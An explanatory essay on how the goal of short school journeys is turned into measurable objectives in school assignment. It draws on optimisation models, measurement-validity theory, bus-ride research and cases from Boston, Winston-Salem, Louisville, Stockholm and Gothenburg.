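# Turning moral goals into measurable objectives: short school journeys and fair school assignment

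## How a moral aim becomes a number

School assignment is how a public authority decides which pupils attend which schools. Short journeys are one of its usual aims. But popular schools fill up, so some children have to travel past their nearest school, and a large district has far too many possible arrangements to compare by hand. Some authorities therefore give part of the work to a computer. Somebody must first turn the aim "no child should have a long way to school" into a quantity to minimise or a limit to respect. This step is called operationalisation, which means replacing a moral or political aim with something that people can measure and compute.

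Choosing a measure of short school journeys sometimes takes hardly any thought. WHQR's *WS/FCS residential boundary changes to improve transportation* (2026) quotes Frank Pantano, an official in the school district of Winston-Salem and Forsyth County, North Carolina, on the calls he gets from families who live a mile from one school but have to drive ten miles to another. If the nearer school has a free place, any sensible measure will favor assigning the child there. The choice of measure is harder when that school is full, because a shorter journey for one child then means a longer one for another.

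### Three ways of assigning pupils

In the simplest arrangement, the authority draws a line around each school, and every child who lives inside the line has a place there. The enclosed area is called the school's catchment area; Americans speak of attendance boundaries. Winston-Salem works largely this way, and about two-thirds of its pupils go to the school assigned to their address. *A community-driven optimization framework for redrawing school attendance boundaries* (Guan, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that redraws 67 of the district's boundaries at once, for more than 50,000 pupils. The district presented three draft maps to the public. In May 2026 its school board voted six to three for new boundaries, the first update in more than three decades, according to WFAE's *WS/FCS approves new residential boundaries for 2027-28 school year* (2026).

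Some places let families apply to schools outside their own area, either instead of using a map or alongside it. More than two-thirds of countries in the OECD, a group of mostly rich states, have widened school choice since the 1980s. When a school is oversubscribed, meaning it has more applicants than places, priority rules determine how applicants are ranked. Most schools in England rank them mainly by geography, as the policy briefing *Modifying school choice for more equitable access in England* explains. Winston-Salem also has priority rules for pupils who don't want their default school. It favours those who live in the right cluster of schools, have a sibling at the school or have a parent on its staff, and a lottery decides the rest.

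Central matching takes the decision away from the individual school. Families submit ranked lists, an outside agency runs all the lists through one set of rules, and each child gets at most one offer. Neilson's *The Rise of Coordinated Choice and Assignment Systems in Education Markets* found such systems in 60 per cent of 149 countries. That count is generous because it includes university admissions and any country where even one city or group of schools uses such a system.

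Deferred acceptance is one procedure for central matching. Every child first applies to the school at the top of the family's list. Each school provisionally holds the applicants with the highest priority, up to its number of places, and rejects the others. Rejected children apply to the next school on their lists, which ranks them together with the children it already holds, so a child held in one round can be rejected in a later one. The procedure ends and the offers become final only when no rejected child has a school left to try.

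Distance enters these arrangements in different ways. With catchment areas, the length of journeys depends on where the boundaries are drawn. An oversubscribed school can give priority to children who live closer. Deferred acceptance doesn't calculate total travel time, so distance affects the result only if the priorities favor children who live nearby or if families rank nearby schools higher. A program can therefore run the procedure correctly and still send children across the city in both directions.

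### Four pupils and two schools

Take two schools, North and South, with two places each, and four pupils.

| Pupil | Minutes to North | Minutes to South |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 5 | 20 |
| Ben | 10 | 30 |
| Cem | 35 | 45 |
| Dia | 15 | 10 |

People who all want short journeys can agree on every number in the table and still disagree about who should go to North. It has room for two, and Ana, Ben and Cem all live closer to it than to South. Ana lives nearest to North. Ben's journey would grow the most if he went to South instead, by 20 minutes. Cem has a long journey to either school, including 45 minutes to South. Dia lives closer to South, but only by five minutes, so going to North would be no great hardship.

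### What an optimising program does

Optimisation is the search for the best permitted decision. AMPL's *Mathematical Optimization*, an introduction from the makers of a modelling language, divides any such problem into decision variables, constraints and an objective function.

The decision variables represent the choices to be made. In the example there is one per pupil, equal to 1 if the pupil goes to North and 0 if the pupil goes to South. Constraints are conditions that every acceptable solution must meet, even if breaking them would improve the objective. Each school in the example has two places, so exactly two of the four variables must equal 1. That leaves six possible plans. The objective function is the single number that the program makes as small or as large as possible. With only six plans, the program can compute this number for each of them and return the plan with the best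 value.

If the programmer leaves out the objective to stay neutral, any plan that fills the places correctly is acceptable, and the program can stop at the first one it finds. If it works through the list alphabetically, Ana and Ben go to North, and Cem travels 45 minutes because Cem's name comes later in the alphabet. The program still assigns some children longer journeys than others, even though it has no instruction about fairness. The same can happen when the objective concerns only efficiency. A program that minimises total travel time scores four journeys of 20 minutes the same as three of 5 minutes and one of 65, because both plans total 80 minutes.

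Real models are larger but have the same parts. Bertsimas and Delarue, in *Policy Analytics in Public School Operations*, wrote one for a five-week summer programme that Boston runs for pupils with special needs. In 2019 the programme had 3,758 pupils and 11 schools. The model has a variable x for every pairing of a pupil with a school, equal to 1 if that pupil attends that school and 0 otherwise. The objective is to minimise

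Σ (distance from pupil to school × x) + γ × (number of classrooms in use)

where Σ means "add up over all pupils and schools". The constraints are that each pupil gets exactly one school, that no classroom takes more pupils than it can hold, and that no school opens more classrooms than it has. The Greek letter γ (gamma) is the price of a classroom in units of distance. If γ is 50 kilometres, opening another classroom pays off only when it shortens the pupils' journeys by more than 50 kilometres in total. No term in the formula concerns the longest journey, or who has it.

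Boston's actual assignment in 2019 placed pupils an average of 3.93 kilometres from school. The model's plans averaged roughly 3.5 kilometres, and Bertsimas and Delarue estimated that the cheapest plan would have cut the programme's total cost by 8 per cent. For the summer of 2021, district staff used a simplified version of the model that minimised average distance and let them vary the limits on each site.

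In a problem of this size, the program has to rule out whole families of plans without examining each one, and it can run out of time before proving that no better plan exists. Guan and colleagues gave each version of their Winston-Salem model ten hours and 30 attempts. Only one version, which aimed solely to keep classmates together as they move from one level of school to the next, reached a proven optimum. The others ended with the best plan found so far, and better ones may exist.

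A solution proven optimal is best only as measured by the formula. The University of Bayreuth's *Optimization* explains that opinion has no bearing on which solution is optimal in the model, but whether that solution is what the user wants is usually a matter of opinion, and people who disagree about it have to revise the model.

### From the aim to the formula

Much of the moral choice therefore comes before the program runs. *Problem Formulation and Fairness* (Passi and Barocas, 2019) draws on six months of fieldwork with a corporate data science team, which kept renegotiating how to turn its goal into a computable problem, rarely with explicit moral considerations in mind. The paper also discusses how some American universities calculate the discount needed to persuade each applicant to enrol, which tends to direct money towards wealthier students who will pay the remaining fees. If the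 universities had aimed for the most diverse class that reaches a given graduation rate, the calculation would have selected different students.

To turn "short journeys for all" into code, the designer has to name the harm, choose a measurable quantity, decide whose journeys count, combine the measurements into one number, and weigh that number against other aims.

Naming the harm means saying what is bad about a long journey, which might be the child's tiredness or the cost of the buses. Reducing one can make the other worse. Full buses are cheaper to run, but a bus that stops for more children keeps those picked up first on board for longer. Bertsimas and Delarue write that in Boston's assignment step, the quantity they really cared about was the district's spending on transport. They used distance as a proxy, a measurable substitute for that spending, because computing every bus route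 inside the assignment model would have been intractable.

The authority must be able to obtain the measure for every pupil. Boston's assignment model used straight-line distance. Guan and colleagues used driving distance rather than driving time so that traffic would not affect the figures. When the district announced its new boundaries, Winston-Salem/Forsyth County Schools' *Board of Education Wrap-Up* reported a different measure, an average saving of 1.19 miles per bus route. That average can't be used to work out how long any particular child spends on the bus.

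The total also depends on which journeys it includes. The Winston-Salem model counts each pupil's drive to the school assigned by address, although about a third of pupils attend a different one. The district did this because it wanted to reset the default assignments first and forecast later how many families would choose other schools. The calculation therefore leaves out the actual drive of a child who attends a specialised school across the county.

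Boston's model combines pupils' journeys by adding them up. For each school, Guan and colleagues divide the total distance that its newly assigned pupils would drive by the total that the same pupils drive under the old boundaries, then take a weighted sum of these ratios across schools. Suppose the old total is 100 miles for one school's pupils and 400 for another's. An extra mile raises the first ratio by 0.01 and the second by only 0.0025, so with equal weights it counts four times as much at the first school. There may be good reasons to use proportions, but this is a different rule from adding up miles, and a parent could hardly tell from the finished map which rule was used.

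Last, the designer has to combine the number with other aims. A cost is usually easy to write as an objective, but fairness has no generally accepted formula. *A Guide to Formulating Equity and Fairness in an Optimization Model* (Chen and Hooker, 2021) makes this point and surveys 19 candidates. A designer can put a fairness measure into the objective, or keep the objective as it is and require a minimum level of fairness as a constraint. The same choice exists for other aims. Bertsimas and Delarue's γ sets an exchange rate between distance and classrooms, but they also describe a version that minimises the cost of classrooms while keeping distance below a fixed threshold.

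The choice of objective changed the results in Guan and colleagues' trial runs for Winston-Salem, which kept the pupils and schools the same. Every run kept schools within capacity and capped the increase in any pupil's drive. Under the old boundaries, the average drive to high school was 4.03 miles, and the index of segregation between poorer pupils and the rest was 0.41, on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). The run that targeted travel alone cut the average drive to 3.75 miles but raised the index to 0.53. Targeting segregation alone lowered the index to 0.36 but lengthened the average drive to 4.12 miles. A run that gave four aims equal weight, and limited how far any school could differ from the district's social mix, cut the average drive to 3.94 miles and left the index at 0.41.

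In the high schools, the travel-only program separated poorer pupils from the others as a by-product of shortening drives, but the same objective slightly lowered the segregation index in elementary and middle schools. The designers could not have known that the effect would differ between school levels without measuring it.

Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, separate disputes about how to measure an agreed idea from disputes about which idea to measure. They argue that the second kind are disputes about values, and that people should conduct them openly as such, because mathematics hides them from those the system affects most. Winston-Salem's dispute over which pupils count as poor was of the first kind. The researchers' first index used five census variables and put about 40 per cent of pupils in the lower-status group. When they reviewed the results with the district,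 they saw that the index missed some rural areas with many low-income white families. They added two simpler indices and counted pupils as lower-status if their area fell in the bottom third on any of the three, which raised the share to about half. Better measurement could settle that dispute, at least roughly. But more accurate travel times won't settle whether Cem's 45 minutes should weigh more than the 20 that Ben stands to lose, because that is a question about values.

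## What a short journey is meant to protect

How much Cem's 45 minutes should count depends partly on how the journey affects Cem. People who want short journeys want to prevent different harms, such as lost sleep, road accidents, missed school days or less time at home. Minutes measure some of these harms well and others badly.

### A different measure for each reason

Sleep depends on when a child has to leave home. Suppose North starts at 8:00 and South at 9:00. Cem would have to leave at 7:25 for the 35-minute journey to North, but at 8:15 for the 45-minute journey to South. An authority that cared only about sleep would record departure times and choose the longer journey. Departures can be very early. City Limits, a New York news outlet, cites a study of 17 school bus routes in New Orleans where a quarter of rides took more than 50 minutes and some pick-ups were as early as 5 a.m.

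A child's safety depends more on the route than on its length. A child can be injured at a dangerous crossing on a five-minute walk, though the crossing doesn't affect when the child gets up. *Do Long Bus Rides Drive Down Academic Outcomes* (Cordes, Rick and Schwartz, 2021) explains that New York's bus rules treat danger separately from distance. Pupils in grades 3 to 6 normally have to live at least a mile from school to get free transport, but the city makes exceptions for unsafe traffic and for children at risk of crime on the way.

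Independence is closer to a yes-or-no matter of whether a child can get to school without an adult. If Dia has to cross a main road to walk to South, Dia might need a parent for that 10-minute walk but manage the 15-minute walk to North alone. For attendance, it matters how often the journey goes wrong. A child who misses the only bus may miss the whole day, while a child with a long walk can still get there late.

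Time with family depends on the length of the whole trip, and the ride can be less than half of it. The New York bus riders in a study by Cordes and her co-authors spent an average of 21 minutes on the bus and about 51 minutes on the whole trip, including the walk to the stop and the wait at school after the bus arrived. These children lived an average of 2.14 miles from school, so they could have walked there in about the same time.

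The hope for a local community is about which children go to school together. Two neighbours can each have a five-minute journey to different schools. O'Brien, Hill and Contreras (2018), in *An Evaluation of Equity in the Boston Public Schools' Home-Based Assignment Policy*, measured this with the formula

1 − Σ p²

where p is the share of a neighbourhood's pupils who attend a given school, and the sum runs over all schools. The result is the chance that two children picked at random from the neighbourhood attend different schools. It is 0 if they all go to the same one and 0.5 if they split evenly between two. Minutes don't appear in the formula at all.

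### What long bus rides do to attendance and test scores

The New York study covers more than 120,000 bus riders in grades 3 to 6 between 2011 and 2017. Children with long rides had slightly higher test scores than children with short ones, but this simple comparison is misleading. Almost 95 per cent of those who rode for over an hour attended a school their family had chosen, and families willing to travel that far may differ from others in ways that also affect test scores.

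Cordes and colleagues therefore compared children on the same bus route. The children who board first ride longest, and who boards first depends largely on where the other riders happen to live. The researchers also adjusted for each child's results in the previous year, which should account for much of the difference in motivation.

They found little or no effect from rides shorter than 45 minutes. Longer rides lowered attendance by 0.17 to 0.28 percentage points among pupils at district-choice schools, which are traditional public schools other than the one assigned by address. That is at most half a day in a 180-day school year. The share of these pupils who missed at least a tenth of the year rose by about 1 percentage point, compared with an overall rate of around 12 per cent. Long rides had no effect on test scores at traditional public schools. At charter schools, which are publicly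 funded but independently run, rides of over an hour lowered reading scores by 0.042 standard deviations. This effect is small, since a full standard deviation separates an average pupil from one who outscores about 84 per cent of the others.

The attendance result shrank and was no longer statistically significant when the researchers also adjusted for how far each child lived from school, so travel time itself may not be causing the absences. The charter-school reading result barely changed with the same adjustment.

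The results are consistent with harm starting at 45 minutes, but they don't establish that threshold. The study sorted rides into broad bands, and in the lower bands it could easily have missed a small effect that grew steadily with each minute. It also had little data on very long rides, since only 517 pupils rode for over an hour in 2017.

Research in Washington found a difference in absence at much shorter travel times. *Time to School and Student Outcomes in DC* compared classmates by estimated travel time by car or public transport. According to Cordes and colleagues' summary, pupils with a 14-minute journey missed about one more day a year than those with a 3-minute journey, with no difference in test scores. This effect is larger than New York's, although the journeys were much shorter. But the analysis assumed that every extra minute has the same effect, so it couldn't have detected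 a threshold. It was also less able to rule out differences between families as the cause. The New York design is more convincing, but neither study gives an authority good reason to treat 44 minutes as harmless and 46 as harmful.

Long journeys may also make pupils change schools. Cordes and colleagues describe a Baltimore study by Stein, Burdick-Will and Grigg (2020), in which high school pupils who travelled for over an hour by public transport were about three times as likely to transfer as those who travelled for less than ten minutes. Nearly half of those who transferred ended up at a school that was closer to home but lower ranked. Long rides didn't lead to more school moves in New York, but those children were younger and travelled by school bus.

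The evidence on sleep is indirect. Several studies have found that pupils do better when school starts later, and it is reasonable to expect an early pick-up to do the same kind of harm as an early start. Cordes and colleagues knew of no research that had tested this.

### Does "minutes to school" measure the right thing?

Jacobs and Wallach offer tests for this kind of question. They call what a measure is supposed to capture a construct, which here is the burden of a journey. Their first test is whether the measure is reliable. If nothing about a child's journey has changed, the measure should give roughly the same figure on Tuesday as on Monday. A different figure next year needn't be an error, since New York's bus routes often change from year to year.

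They then ask about construct validity, meaning how meaningful and useful the measurements are as a measure of that construct. They treat validity as a matter of degree and divide it into seven aspects. One is face validity, which is whether the figures look plausible. Minutes easily pass this test because a 45-minute journey looks worse than a 5-minute one.

Minutes do worse on content validity, which requires a measure to cover the whole construct, include nothing irrelevant and combine the parts in the right way. Measuring a journey in minutes leaves out the dangerous crossing, and counting only minutes on the bus also leaves out the walk and the wait. Adding up minutes treats each one as equally harmful, which the New York results give some reason to doubt.

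A measure has convergent validity when it agrees with other sound measures of the same thing. Travel time and distance often agree, but not always. Among Boston sixth-graders at the city's top-rated schools, Latino pupils travelled a shorter distance on average than Black pupils (1.75 miles against nearly 2), but their journeys took longer (13.5 minutes against 12.5). Which group has the longer journey therefore depends on whether the city measures distance or time.

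A measure lacks discriminant validity if it also captures something it isn't meant to measure. In New York, a long ride partly reflects a family's preference for a particular school. An authority that treats every long ride as a hardship would therefore count some families' first-choice placements as failures.

A measure has predictive validity if it can forecast related things that aren't built into it. Ride time predicts attendance in New York, but only weakly. A measure has hypothesis validity if its results support theories that people hold about the construct, for instance that pupils with burdensome journeys are more likely to leave. The Baltimore transfers fit that theory. Jacobs and Wallach admit that the line between the two kinds of validity is blurred.

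The last aspect, consequential validity, concerns what happens when people act on the measurements. It can't be judged from the measure alone, because it depends on the authority's other goals.

Authorities often use a measure that fails some of these tests because it is the one they have data for. Passi and Barocas, who use the term problem formulation for operationalisation in data science, followed a team working with a company that sold car dealers the details of people with poor credit who needed a loan. The company wanted to supply better leads, and the team decided that a good lead was someone a dealer would finance. Few dealers shared their decisions, so the team turned to credit scores, and finally to whether a score was above 500. Each step was a sensible response to missing data, but the last proxy was far from the original goal. The team couldn't predict even that proxy well,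 and the company halted the project. School authorities can make similar substitutions, replacing the burden of a journey with its duration, and then duration with distance on a map.

The form of the target matters too. *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (2023) gives the example of a program that picks taxpayers for audit. The program can predict how much tax each person has misreported, or only whether the amount exceeds a threshold, and the choice greatly changes who gets audited. The choice of target also changes where the four pupils go. Minimising total travel time gives 70 minutes, with Ana and Ben at North and Cem travelling 45 minutes to South. If the program instead minimises the number of children who travel for 45 minutes or more, Cem has to go to North, and either Ana or Ben loses a place there.

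### Boston's "good schools, close to home"

Until 2014, Boston had three large school zones, and families could apply to any school in their own zone, any school within a mile of home and some citywide schools. Some children travelled as much as ten miles. *Evaluation of Boston Public Schools' Home-Based Assignment Plan* (O'Brien and Hill, 2020) lists the reasons people gave for change when the city reconsidered this system: unequal access to good schools, some parents' wish for schools closer to home, and the prospect of shorter commutes, which might also save money.

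Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology simulated how families would choose schools under competing assignment plans. *Simulating Alternative School Choice Options in Boston* gives each plan separate scores for criteria including access to quality, proximity to home, the area buses would have to cover, diversity and community. Boston's School Committee approved the home-based assignment plan in March 2013, and it took effect for kindergarten and sixth grade in the 2014–15 school year.

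The plan gave each home address its own list of schools. The district sorted schools into four tiers based on their pupils' scores in state tests and how those scores had changed over time, with Tier 1 the best. A family's list contained

- the two nearest Tier 1 schools
- the four nearest schools in Tier 1 or 2
- the six nearest schools in Tiers 1 to 3
- every school within a mile of home.

One school could satisfy several of these rules. There was no distance limit, so the second-nearest Tier 1 school went on a family's list even if it was three miles away. The district measured distance in a straight line. It also added citywide schools, any school that a sibling attended and some special programmes to the list. Families ranked the schools on their list, and a lottery with priority rules assigned the places.

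O'Brien and colleagues evaluated the plan for the Boston Area Research Initiative, a university partnership. They compared journeys in the three years before the change with those in the three years after it, so other changes in the city could also have affected the results. The average distance for kindergartners fell from 1.4 to 1.15 miles, and the estimated one-way trip from 10.3 to 9 minutes. Long trips shrank more. Three-quarters of kindergartners had a trip of 13.9 minutes or less before the change, and 11.1 minutes or less after it. Sixth-graders saved only about 20 seconds on average.

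The plan shortened journeys, but most were already short. The journey times were rush-hour estimates that ignored the detours buses make, so real rides were probably longer. Evidence from New York suggests that saving a minute or two on a ten-minute trip does little for attendance or test scores. The better case for the savings is that they give families more time and lower bus costs.

Access to good schools remained very unequal. To measure it, the evaluators divided each school's places by the number of children who had that school on their list, then added up these shares across the schools on each child's list. A school with 40 places that appears on 200 lists adds 0.2 to each of those children's totals. The average kindergartner had 0.32 of a Tier 1 place by this count. In Roxbury, Mattapan and Dorchester, neighbourhoods where many Black families live, the figure was 0.14. Those areas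 had fewer Tier 1 schools nearby and more children competing for each place. Only 12 per cent of Black kindergartners attended a Tier 1 school, compared with 44 per cent of white kindergartners. These gaps existed under the old zones, and the plan did not narrow them.

Black kindergartners travelled about 1 mile on average if they attended a Tier 4 school and 1.33 miles if they attended a Tier 1 school. Consequential validity matters here because a program that measured only distance would rate the Tier 4 group as the more successful one.

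A shortcut in the formulation made things worse for sixth-graders. The district built their lists by taking schools with a kindergarten, adding the middle schools linked to the students' current schools, and deleting any school without a sixth grade. This left more than half of the sixth-graders in Jamaica Plain and Roslindale, and over a third of those in Roxbury, with no Tier 1 school on their list, although the policy promised two.

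Although the plan shortened journeys, it didn't create neighbourhood schools either. In an average neighbourhood, kindergartners attended 11 different schools before the change and 10 after it, while the number for sixth-graders rose from 8 to 9. The evaluators' explanation was that each list centred on a single home, so children a few streets apart could get different nearest schools.

The district kept revising its definition of quality. Boston Public Schools' *Update on Home-Based Assignment Plan* (2016) records new tiers for 2016–17 and plans for a new School Quality Framework the following year. These changes can alter the results even if the schools stay the same. The number of Asian sixth-graders at Tier 1 schools jumped in 2016–17, apparently because the district had moved one school with many Asian pupils from Tier 2 to Tier 1.

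### Is closeness worth much without good schools nearby?

The evaluation strengthened an old objection. If the good schools are in a few neighbourhoods, a rule that favours closeness gives the best places to the children who already live there. CommonWealth Magazine's *Report on Boston school assignment plan is troubling* summed up the finding by calling "equal access to quality closer to home" an oxymoron in a city like Boston. Daniel O'Brien, who led the evaluation, said in Northeastern University's *Here's what happened when Boston tried to assign students good schools* that a city can give all its children the same access to good schools only if every part of it has some. On this view, shortening a journey to a bad school does the child little good and may make the assignment look successful.

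One reply is that distant schools benefit pupils less than they seem to. *Still Worth the Trip* uses the partly random assignment of pupils in Boston and New York to separate the effect of travel from differences between families. Travelling to a school outside the neighbourhood had little or no effect on test scores or college attendance. The paper's explanation is that the more distant schools were only modestly better at raising achievement, given where the pupils started. If so, pupils gain less from a long journey than their parents would expect from a school's raw test results. But the study also found that travel increased integration for those who chose it, and a school can be better in ways that test scores and college attendance don't measure.

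Others reply that closeness has a value of its own. Parents consistently prefer nearby schools, and O'Brien and colleagues point to practical reasons, such as who will look after the child after school while the parents are still at work. I would give these reasons more weight than families' choices, because some families choose a nearby school only because they can't get to a better one. The Washington report's data didn't show which families these were.

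The evaluators proposed putting more good schools in the neighbourhoods that lack them. Boston already used an Opportunity Index, which takes account of factors such as local crime and poverty, to distribute certain school funds, according to the Boston Area Research Initiative's *Pursuing Equity in Boston Public Schools*. But improving schools takes years, and the district has to assign children every autumn. In the meantime, the evaluators recommended building sixth-grade lists from schools that have a sixth grade and taking account of how many children compete for each place. Both changes would distribute existing places more fairly, but no change to the lists would bring Tier 1 schools closer to Mattapan, where kindergartners who attended one travelled more than 2.5 miles on average.

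## Which journeys count, and how they are measured

Boston drew up each family's list of schools by straight-line distance. This is easy to measure because it needs only two addresses, but children can't travel in straight lines. How much this matters depends on where a child lives, as it does for every other choice about measurement. Each choice makes some pupils look nearer to a school than they are, or others farther away, which can change who gets in when places are short.

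### Straight line or route

On a regular street grid, a child who goes a metres east and b metres north travels a + b metres, while the straight line measures √(a² + b²). The route is between 1 and about 1.41 times as long as the line. If every pupil had the same ratio, ranking them by straight line would give the same order as ranking them by route. But if a child lives 600 metres from a school across a river, and the only bridge is two kilometres upstream, the route is about 4.6 kilometres, more than seven times the line. Straight lines make children near rivers, railways and motorways look much nearer to school than they are. Children with a direct road to school then look far away by comparison, and may lose their places.

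This can happen to the four pupils. Let the minutes in their table be walking times at 80 metres a minute, and suppose that every route is straight except Ben's route to South, where a canal makes him walk 2,400 metres to a school 600 metres away on the map. Measured by route, the plan with the lowest total is still the 70-minute one, with Ana and Ben at North. A program that uses straight lines puts Ben 7.5 minutes from South instead of 30, so it sends Ana and Cem to North and Ben and Dia to South. It calculates a total of 57.5 minutes, but the real total is 80. Ben now walks 30 minutes instead of 10, while Cem walks 35 instead of 45. North is full, so Ben can go there only if Ana or Cem gives up a place.

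Swedish law leaves municipalities less freedom here than Boston had. Charlotta Kronblad, who has a background in law, explains the rules in a chapter of *Algorithmic Rule* (Vinge and Fjaestad, 2025). Children should get the school their parents choose, unless this would keep another child from a place at a nearby school. If a municipality ranks children by geography, legal practice requires it to measure distance by walking or cycling route.

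The City of Stockholm's *Rules for decision on school placement* measures distance along the Traffic Office's registered network of walking and cycling paths. The rules exclude straight lines, car routes and public transport. The city uses these distances to compare how much farther each applicant would have to go to another school, and to place children whose parents didn't apply anywhere. For these children, "close to home" means about two kilometres up to grade 3, three kilometres in grades 4 to 6 and four in grades 7 to 9.

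Guidelines from Trelleborg, on the south coast, define a school near home as one within three kilometres by travel route, for pupils of all ages (Trelleborgs kommun, 2023). If no municipal school is that close, the nearest one counts as near. The municipality measures from the pupil's registered address, using the national road database.

A pupil with only one school within three kilometres of home gets priority there over pupils who have several, which can have odd results near the three-kilometre line. Suppose two neighbours both live one kilometre from the same school, and the next school is 2.9 kilometres from one and 3.1 from the other. The second child has only one nearby school and goes ahead of the first, who has to compete for a place. A small measurement error can therefore change who gets priority. Trelleborgs kommun warns that the point it measures to, beside the school's street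 address, may not be the entrance that pupils use. On a large site, the two could be 200 metres apart, as much as the difference between the neighbours' distances to the next school.

Measuring from a child's registered address can also mislead. A child who spends every other week with each parent has two journeys to school but only one registered address. If the other parent lives far from the school, the measured journey is shorter than the real one for half the year.

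### Distance or time, and by what means

Distance is the same all day, and a parent can check it on a map, but travel time usually reflects the burden of a journey better. Stockholm's four-kilometre benchmark is a 50-minute walk at 80 metres a minute, but a 16-minute bicycle ride at 15 kilometres an hour. A limit in metres treats a teenager who can cycle and one who can't as equally near. Distance also understates the burden for pupils who face a steep hill or two changes of bus, and overstates it for those who live beside a fast, direct bus line. Switching from distance to time can even reverse which of two groups has the longer journey, as it did for Latino and Black sixth-graders in Boston.

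Measuring journeys in minutes requires choosing a means of transport. Car times make a school six kilometres away look close, even for a child whose family has no car. Times by public transport favour those who live beside a stop. Stockholm's walking network leaves public transport out, so it overstates the burden for a child who would take a direct bus. There is still a good case for leaving it out, because timetables change and a city would not want its order of priority to change with them. A six-year-old may also be unable to take a bus alone.

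Travel times also vary over the day. A driving time measured at noon understates the journey of a pupil who must cross a busy road at eight in the morning. Rush-hour estimates like Boston's reduce this error. It is harder to avoid in the Jefferson County, Kentucky, school district, which covers Louisville, because most schools there start at 7:40, 8:40 or 9:40, and a single driving time for each stretch of road is unlikely to be right for all three.

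### Walking to the stop, waiting and the journey home

Louisville also shows how much of a journey can happen off the bus. In August 2023 the district introduced bus routes planned by computer by a company called AlphaRoute, and they failed on the first day of school. The district then commissioned an audit from Prismatic Services. *An Assessment of the Transportation Program and the Transportation Activities* includes the questionnaire the district had filled in for AlphaRoute.

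Asked about the longest acceptable walk to a bus stop, the district said the legal limit was half a mile for elementary pupils and a mile for older ones. Its own limits were half as long, but it was willing to extend them. Longer walks allow fewer stops, which shortens the ride. If the authority counts only minutes on the bus, a child's journey can appear shorter even when the child has to walk ten minutes more. In January 2023 AlphaRoute reported a plan with about 570 buses, "longer walking distances" and "longer time on bus for students". It didn't tell the district how many pupils would walk or ride longer.

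Waiting time at school is missing from the figures in the same way. The plan allowed buses to drop pupils off up to 40 minutes before the bell. The auditors saw one bus leave an elementary school at 6:50, although classes began at 7:40, presumably because it also served two other schools with the same start time. Any child it dropped off there waited at least 50 minutes. If the measurement stops at the school gate, that child's journey is recorded as no longer than that of a classmate who rides for the same time but arrives just before the bell.

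The journey home can differ as well. If the afternoon bus reverses the morning order of stops, the child who rode longest in the morning gets off last and has the longest ride again. If it keeps the morning order, that child gets off first. Two children with equally long morning rides, one on each kind of route, therefore look equally far from school in the morning figures, although one spends much longer on the bus each day.

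In Louisville, AlphaRoute "un-mirrored" most bus runs, so a child's afternoon run could have a different driver and different stops from the morning run. Prismatic Services estimated that between 80 and 90 per cent of runs were un-mirrored. AlphaRoute believed that un-mirroring would reduce the number of buses by 10 per cent, but gave the auditors no evidence for this.

These figures can be predictions or records. A predicted time comes from a model, while a delivered time is what a clock or GPS device shows after the bus has run. An authority has to choose a plan using predicted times because it can't try out every plan on real children. But prediction errors affect some pupils more than others. When one bus makes three runs in a morning, a delay on the first can carry over to the next two, so predictions understate journey times for pupils on the last run.

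The auditors found signs of this in a December 2023 survey of principals. Of those at schools with the earliest start times, 56 per cent said their last morning bus arrived by the bell, compared with 3 per cent in the middle group and none in the latest. When the auditors visited 12 schools a month later, they found late buses about equally often at all three main start times, so the pattern may be weaker than it appears in the survey.

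### All pupils, or only those entitled to transport

A district that averages only the journeys of pupils entitled to a bus leaves out the child who lives just inside the walking limit and walks for 35 minutes. A change in who is entitled can also alter this average without changing anyone's journey. Averaging all pupils' journeys includes that child, but many short walks can then pull the average down and hide long rides.

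Not every pupil entitled to transport rides the bus. The Louisville district apparently gave AlphaRoute a list of every entitled pupil, without an estimate of how many would ride. The district counted riders only once a year, and one of its leaders told the auditors that it relied on "gut feeling". A program that plans for pupils who never board sets aside seats and loading time for them, which makes the remaining riders look farther from school than they are. The resulting plan may also use more buses than necessary.

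Anne Arundel County in Maryland instead studied how many pupils actually rode, then deliberately assigned more pupils to a bus than it could hold. In 2023–24 it used 519 buses for 64,085 entitled pupils, while Louisville used 554 in the morning and 564 in the afternoon for 62,702. The auditors admit that the two districts aren't fully comparable, but Anne Arundel covers a larger area, so the difference at least suggests that its approach reduces the number of buses needed.

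Some pupils are missing from the figures because they can't get a bus at all. Louisville staff told the auditors that they had steered some children to other schools because there was no transport to the school the children wanted. Nobody kept a full count, but one employee recorded 57 transfer requests over missing transport, some of which the district resolved by providing it. A child who gives up on a distant school for lack of a bus may be recorded as having a short journey, which looks like a success in the data.

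### Gothenburg, 2020

In the spring of 2020, Gothenburg first used a program to place children in its schools, a job administrators had previously done by hand with spreadsheets. According to AI CERTs, a company that sells AI certifications, it placed roughly 12,000 pupils. Kronblad, whose son was placed that year, wrote about the case in the *Guardian* in April 2026, describing an injustice that arrived "quietly, disguised as efficiency". QOSHE reposted the article as *I took an algorithm to court in Sweden. The algorithm won* (2026).

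The city published the placements on 30 April. According to Kronblad's chapter, pupils from her son's primary school had gone on to the same lower secondary school for more than a decade, but his class was split among eight schools. Four children from one block had places at four different schools. Some children in the city had to travel more than ten kilometres, while others had no place at a school they could see from the kitchen window.

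The main error was that the program measured distance in a straight line, although a large river divides the city. About a hundred children from Majorna, on one side, got places at Lindholmen, on the other. The two look close on a map, but the children would have had to take a tram, a bus and a boat to get to school.

Measuring distance in a straight line doesn't explain every bad placement. A school more than eight kilometres away in a straight line is at least that far by road. In early summer, the school authority admitted that it had ignored the city's own rule against placements beyond eight kilometres, and it offered to correct the placements of the 450 children affected. The offer didn't cover a child whom the program had wrongly sent to a school five kilometres away.

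According to Kronblad's summary, the city's auditors reported in March 2021 that the school authority had ignored headteachers and the software's developers when they warned it about the straight-line distances. They also found that the system took too little account of parents' wishes and that some schools had the wrong address in the data. The authority made only a few spot checks before publishing the decisions, partly because it feared that administrators would be tempted to alter individual ones, and the official who formally made the decisions had not seen them.

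The various totals in accounts of the case count different things:

- The figure of 12,000 covers all the pupils the program was meant to place, rightly or wrongly.
- The hundred or so from Majorna are one group who ended up across the river.
- The 450 are those placed beyond the city's eight-kilometre limit.
- The "several hundred" in Kronblad's chapter are children who spent all of lower secondary school somewhere that lawful code would never have sent them.
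- Her "thousands" are all the children with a wrong placement, including those who lost a place because of an error in someone else's.

The last total is the least certain. Counting the children who were assigned to the wrong school would require running a corrected program on the same data and comparing the results. Even a child with a short journey might have a place that should have gone to another child.

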